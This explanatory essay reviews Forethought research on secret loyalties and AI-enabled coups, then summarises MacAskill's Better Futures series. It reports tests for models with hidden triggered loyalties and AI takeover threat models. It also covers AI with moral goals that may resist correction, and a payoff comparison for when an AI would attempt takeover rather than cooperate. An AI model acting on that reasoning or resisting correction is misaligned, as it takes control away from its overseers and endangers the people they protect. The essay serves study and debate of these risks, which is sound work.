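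In Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues propose building test models with known secret loyalties and checking which existing defences catch them. They explain that some of these loyalties would appear only in response to a narrow trigger, while others would influence a model's judgement all the time, so defences that catch one sort could miss the other. They also ask whether researchers can find a secret loyalty by examining a model's inner workings, and whether they can then remove it.

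Formation Research, a small group that builds such test models, says in *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* that few people do this work. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, names only Forethought, Formation Research and the poster's own organisation, EuroSafeAI, as the main groups working on the wider problem.

The work has had less visible effect on policy. Forethought says its research has fed into AI companies' plans and that it advises staff at leading companies, but its list of achievements includes no specific safeguard that a company, government or army has adopted. The largest AI companies did make a joint commitment at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, their executives signed a "morally binding" document that recommends internal controls and leaves audits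 to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. The 2025 report recommended independent auditors and government oversight because senior executives might be the ones plotting, so self-policing omits the most important safeguard.

### How likely is it?

Unlike the 2025 report, *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a LessWrong post of 26 November 2026, puts a probability on each route. It estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that someone solves alignment. The post is a copy of an article in Forethought's newsletter and doesn't give the author's real name.

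More than half of this risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the head of a democratic government teaming up with a leading AI company. The risk from routes that involve only a company leader is lower, about 8 percentage points in total, because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

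The author reached these figures by combining gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. The 23% applies only if both assumptions hold. If there were an even chance of that, these scenarios would add only about 12 percentage points to the overall risk.

The figure also doesn't measure the chance of a coup, because an autocrat whose country wins the AI race already has power at home and doesn't need to overthrow anyone. The 2025 report is mainly about seizing control of one country, and it features company leaders prominently in its list of suspects and its scenarios. In the newer estimates, the main concern is heads of government, whom the report's safeguards restrain least.

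The low figure for company leaders depends on governments noticing the danger in time. The 2025 report warns that a company could hide how capable its systems are. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power. The top companies are only a few months apart, but Cotra thinks an intelligence explosion would make the situation far more dangerous. If governments could not see what companies' internal systems can do, the 8-point figure would probably be too low.

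### Objections

Some readers of the report objected that coups and AI takeover are not separate risks. A person attempting a coup would have to trust AI systems to seize power, and would struggle to get people to check those systems, because most people would oppose the plan. If the AI were misaligned, it might then keep the power for itself. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that this could happen, and warn that someone might stage a coup with AI that only appears loyal and might later overthrow that person.

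A more awkward version of the objection is that a successful human coup might prevent an AI takeover by ending the race between companies. If rule by one person were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, preventing coups could do more harm than good. But a coup in one country would not necessarily end an international race. And if AI systems seized power and then handed it to a person, that would suggest that alignment was going fairly well and that AI takeover was already less likely. Many safeguards, including audits, better security and openness about what AI systems can do, help against both dangers. But each measure has to be checked separately. Merging all AI projects into one, for instance, might reduce the risk of AI takeover but make a coup easier.

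The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier doubt that automation would free rulers from unreliable subordinates. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky 2026) summarises the argument, which they made in Foreign Affairs in October 2026. Dictators usually have to choose between loyal subordinates and competent ones, because a capable general could also become a serious rival. AI may not remove this choice, because someone has to build, maintain and retrain the systems. The ruler would come to depend on a few engineers whose work is too technical for him to judge, and who could delay a warning or hide a threat. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes replaced them.

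Many autocracies would also have to rent their AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data centre central to the United Arab Emirates' AI plans, which gives the US government leverage over it. In June 2026 a US export order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

Gunitsky and Schneier are writing about autocrats in general rather than about Forethought's report. The main disagreement is about how far automation will go. The 2025 report assumes AI that can replace the engineers too, whereas Gunitsky expects AI systems to need human staff for the foreseeable future. As long as they do, the engineers are a check on rulers. They are also a danger, since an engineer who secretly controls a ruler's systems poses a threat similar to the secret loyalties that Forethought fears.

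Steckler (2026) makes a more practical objection in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*. Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. A swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with complete control of the internet and the power grid. The US military has over two million troops and keeps most of its equipment offline, physically guarded and under human control. It also changes slowly, and used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler thinks that the military is unlikely to give AI enough control for a takeover, and that each additional step a takeover requires makes it less likely.

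Steckler's essay disputes the idea that rogue AI could overthrow governments and does not discuss human coups. Its argument still counts against the report's claim that competition will push armies to adopt fully autonomous weapons quickly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar can reply that millions of AI researchers would speed up military technology, and that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. But an army has to buy the new weapons, learn to use them and retire the old ones, and smarter researchers would not remove all of those delays.

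The objection is much weaker if a president already commands the army, or dismantles democratic checks without using force. Those routes need obedient officials and better political strategy, and a government can install AI software in its offices much faster than an army can replace its tanks.

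## Is a better future worth as much as survival?

Preventing AI takeovers and coups would not settle how good the future will be. Will MacAskill takes up that question in Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of five essays and a supplement published in August 2025. Fin Moorhouse co-wrote two of the essays. MacAskill argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves roughly as much priority as making survival more likely.

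### Surviving and Flourishing

The argument models the expected value of the future as roughly S × F. Surviving (S) is the probability that nothing this century locks in a future of almost no value. Human extinction would lock in such a future, and so would a takeover by AI systems with no worthwhile goals. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if we survive, on a scale where extinction scores 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach scores 1.

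In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, the opening essay, MacAskill gives an example where survival (S) is 80% and Flourishing (F) is 10%. The numbers are illustrative, though he describes them as "close to my views". They give the future an expected value of 0.08. Making survival certain would add 0.02, while raising Flourishing to 100% would add 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

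The general formula for this ratio is S(1 − F) / F(1 − S), and its value depends heavily on the inputs. The first four rows below use estimates from the series, and the last shows the ratio for someone pessimistic about survival.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Size of the Flourishing problem relative to the Surviving problem |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 times |
| 95% | 5% | 361 times |
| 80% | 10% | 36 times |
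| 65% | 50% | 1.9 times |
| 10% | 50% | 0.11 times |

Flourishing is the bigger problem whenever S is higher than F. People who think AI will very probably kill everyone should therefore usually put survival first. MacAskill accepts this in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the post that launched the series.

MacAskill and Moorhouse define the scale for F by comparing futures with gambles. A future scores 0.1 if it is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who would much prefer an ordinary good future to that gamble should put F well above 0.1.

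MacAskill also thinks Flourishing deserves more attention because it is likely to be more neglected than survival. People badly want to stay alive, so governments will probably spend more on survival as the dangers become obvious. Judging by the figure US agencies use for the value of a life, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Hardly anyone feels as strongly about subtle moral mistakes thousands of years from now.

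The other reason is that a world that needs saving is probably in poor shape. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is the badly run one, and F averages only 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe is therefore worth about a fifth as much as it would be if F were 10%.

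### Why a great future might be a small target

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future that scores above 0.9 a "eutopia" and anything above 0.5 "mostly great". They argue that even a future most people would consider a utopia might score far lower. Their example is a future with a hundred billion happy people, free to live as they like, on a restored Earth or beyond it, with no war and very little suffering.

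This society could still make an enormous mistake without noticing. It might treat digital minds as property when they deserve rights, or give them votes, after which they might soon outnumber humans and vote away something that mattered. It might also waste most of its resources by pursuing art and learning if only pleasure counts, or by building blissful machines if achievement and friendship matter too.

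A simple model shows how a single flaw could remove most of the future's value. Suppose that value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If six factors are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. With five random factors, the expected product is about 0.03, while the best 0.1% of futures have a value of at least 0.48, about fifteen times as much.

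The result depends on the number of factors, which nobody knows. The expected product is 0.25 with two factors and about 0.001 with ten. The model also excludes futures that are worse than nothing, since no factor can fall below zero, and the supplement to the series likewise assumes that F is positive. Yet a civilisation that filled galaxies with suffering digital minds would plausibly be worse than an empty universe. If F were negative, making survival more likely would do harm.

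MacAskill replies that the series is about making good futures better, and that work to prevent vast suffering also counts as work on Flourishing. He would give suffering about four to ten times as much weight as happiness. But he expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create suffering, and he thinks the risk of vast suffering is hard to reduce. So he leans towards work on making good futures better, though he is "far from certain". His reply explains his priorities but does not fix the model.

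In the EA Forum comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, readers disagreed about whether promoting Flourishing is safer than preventing extinction. One argued that it is, because survival is good only if the future is good. Another, Ben, replied that it is hard to find specific ways to promote Flourishing that are reliably good. For example, giving digital minds rights might protect them, but it could also quickly leave humans powerless. Preventing extinction often seemed to him to be one of the more reliable options.

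MacAskill and Moorhouse also look for moral theories that would make eutopia easier to reach. On some theories, value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect civilisation that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. To reach eutopia, a civilisation that spread further would have to use its resources in almost exactly the right way, because the best uses are probably far better than ordinary ones.

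Other theories put a ceiling on value. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small that value still grows roughly in proportion to resources. If it applies only to the difference humanity makes, one wonderful solar system might get most of the way to the ceiling. But many such theories count goods and bads separately. On those theories, a civilisation spread over 10²² stars would reach the ceiling on goods, yet one star system's worth of bads could cancel at least half of that value.

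A mostly great future is easy to reach only on theories that subtract bads from goods before applying the ceiling on value. These theories have the strange implication that if a million galaxies of good exactly balanced a million galaxies of bad, adding one happy solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

All of this applies only to moral views that can rank every possible future on one numerical scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that this is a very substantive assumption. Someone who thinks many good futures are too different to rank has little reason to accept any single figure for F, and would find the comparison with survival much less informative.

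### Would people find their way there anyway?

Even if very few possible futures are very good, people might reach one by aiming for it. Engineers regularly build working aeroplanes, though very few ways of shaping metal produce one. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore ask whether most people might eventually agree on what is good and try to bring it about.

"Convergence and Compromise" argues that people are unlikely to come to agree on what makes a future good. They already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these help with almost any goal, so that agreement doesn't show that people share ultimate goals. Disagreement about ultimate goals would matter far more once technology made it possible to pursue each of them to the limit. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes, but people might ignore advice that conflicted with what they wanted. If there are objective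 moral truths, they may seem too alien to motivate anyone. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones, even after long reflection.

Greater wealth might make people more generous, since most people want only a limited amount for themselves, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Forethought's third essay estimates that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion.

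MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about bargaining between people with different moral views. If most people wanted a pleasant utopia near home and a minority wanted to fill the universe with happy beings, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. If both groups wanted every galaxy, for different purposes, they would have much less to gain from a deal.

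Bargaining also lets a group threaten to create something its rivals hate unless they give way. If people used 1% of all resources to carry out such threats, and the resulting bads counted a hundred times as much as goods, the future would be worse than extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they have not studied threats in depth, which is a serious gap given how much of their optimism depends on bargaining.

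These arguments changed MacAskill's estimate of F. In *What We Owe The Future* he put it below 1%. He later raised it to nearly 10%, then settled on 5–10% after more analysis. No calculation produces that range, so the ratios in the table are much less certain than their precision suggests.

### Could choices made now last?

Even if the future is likely to fall short, efforts to improve it might make no lasting difference. Most political changes fade as generations and governments come and go, whereas extinction is permanent. In the fourth essay, MacAskill argues that advanced AI could make other changes almost as permanent.

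A dominant government could train an AI to enforce a constitution and put it in charge of the police and military robots. The government could store copies of the AI in several places and periodically run the original to check that later versions still had the same purpose. Leaders might also live indefinitely, or design new generations to share their values. Defenders would probably have a large advantage over attackers across interstellar distances, so whoever first claimed a star system might keep it permanently.

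Rulers could start without all these technologies. A government that could secure its power for ten years might use that time to develop the means to keep power for another twenty, and then for another forty. An AI-enabled coup is one way this could begin. MacAskill expects events this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty about how valuable the future will be, mostly through changes other than extinction or AI takeover.

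He also thinks that if humans died out but other mammals survived, another species would probably build a civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. Even if all life on Earth ended, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at about 50%. The value of preventing extinction therefore depends partly on whether humans would do better than their replacements. The value of preventing AI takeover depends on a similar comparison, because the AI systems would probably build their own civilisation.

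These are good reasons to think some choices could last, but it is harder to know which would make things better. Immortal leaders might entrench their prejudices or grow wiser over the centuries. A space treaty signed now could stop a land grab or get in the way of a better treaty later. MacAskill's case is most convincing about dictatorship, which has a terrible record and removes the rivals and critics who might correct a ruler's mistakes.

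### Viatopia and what to do now

Given this uncertainty, MacAskill proposes aiming for viatopia, a state of society that is well placed to steer towards a near-best future, though not itself ideal. It would probably have very little existential risk, many flourishing moral views, many options still open and a thoughtful way of making major decisions. He thinks committing to a utopia, a finished picture of the ideal society, would be a great mistake because we know so little about the best futures, and he points to the harm that utopian movements did in the twentieth century.

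Viatopia still requires some contentious choices about which moral views deserve protection, whether digital minds can take part in the decisions, and when there has been enough reflection to act.

The fifth essay lists ways to keep options open. New laws and institutions for AI could expire unless renewed. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations on permanent agreements started five years later. New space laws could require international agreement before anyone claimed resources outside the solar system. MacAskill warns that many of his suggestions may be misguided or even harmful.

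In the series' own model, concentrating power raises the expected value of the future, whereas most of the essay's proposals would spread power out. If five independent factors determine the future's value, its expected value is 1/32. If one decision-maker controlled all five, so that they rose and fell together, it would be 1/6, even though no factor had improved on average. MacAskill calls the argument intriguing, but thinks the terrible record of centralised power is a reason to treat it with caution.

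MacAskill considers tractability, or how much difference extra work can make, the weakest part of his case: "if the argument falls down, it falls down here." The supplement estimates that the Flourishing problem is about 100 times as large as the Surviving problem and 10 to 100 times as neglected. If both were equally tractable, extra work on Flourishing would be at least a thousand times as valuable. He claims only that the two are in the same range, because progress on Flourishing is probably harder.

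In reply to sceptics, he points out that AI safety and pandemic protection also looked hopeless a decade ago, until people worked on them. But researchers in those fields can test whether a safeguard works, while nobody will be able to check whether a law passed this decade improved the world a million years from now. Progress on more immediate goals, such as preventing dictatorship or improving the advice AI gives, is easier to test, and those goals would be worth pursuing even if the argument about the distant future failed.

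### Moral diversity and AI character

The series got a second round of discussion in April 2026, when the EA Forum republished it. In *Better Futures Highlight Week*, Toby invited readers to send questions and criticisms to Moorhouse. Forethought published the post *The value of moral diversity* the same month. The 2025 essays already contain one argument for such diversity, which is that if only a few people hold power, the best moral view may have nobody to bargain for it.

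Much of Forethought's 2026 work was about the character of AI systems. The EA Forum lists five posts from late March to late June on how AI should behave, including *AI character is a big deal*, *What should go in a model spec?* and *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*.

MacAskill set out the basic case for good character in AI in the last of the 2025 essays. An AI adviser with good character would push back against a leader's selfish or reckless plans, as a decent human adviser would. Good character might also help if people lost control of AI, because an AI that cared somewhat about humanity might take over without violence and leave people a flourishing society on Earth.

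MacAskill would like AI systems to be uncertain about morality and motivated to find out what is good. He thinks it would be easier to give them a sound way of reasoning about ethics than a correct set of values, because an AI that reasoned fairly well could correct its mistakes, while one with slightly wrong values would probably try to preserve those values.

The main difficulty is that an AI with moral goals may resist correction when it thinks its developers are wrong. MacAskill accepts that there could be a serious trade-off between good values and corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. He also expects companies to prefer predictable models that avoid controversy. If developers failed so badly at alignment that an AI took over, they would probably have failed to give it good values too.

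Being a good citizen in this sense is also in some tension with moral diversity. If one company's model advised hundreds of millions of people, even gentle, well-meant guidance could push them all towards the same opinions. The model would have to help people reason well without steering them all to its own conclusions.

*Risk-Averse AIs*, from June 2026, discusses risk aversion, which could be useful even in an AI with bad goals. The 2025 series briefly describes the idea that an AI has little reason to seize the world if it gains little from having more than a modest amount of resources. Suppose an AI could either cooperate for a guaranteed payment or attempt a takeover with a 10% chance of success and a prize a million times larger. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would attempt the takeover. If the payment gave the AI 90% of the satisfaction it could possibly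 have, it would do better to cooperate.

This works only if the AI trusts people to pay. If it expected its developers to delete or retrain it, cooperating would be risky too. Developers would also need a reliable way to instil risk aversion, which is itself an alignment problem. And the protection would weaken as AI systems became more capable. In the same example, even a risk-averse AI could expect more satisfaction from attempting a takeover than from the payment if it had a 95% chance of success.
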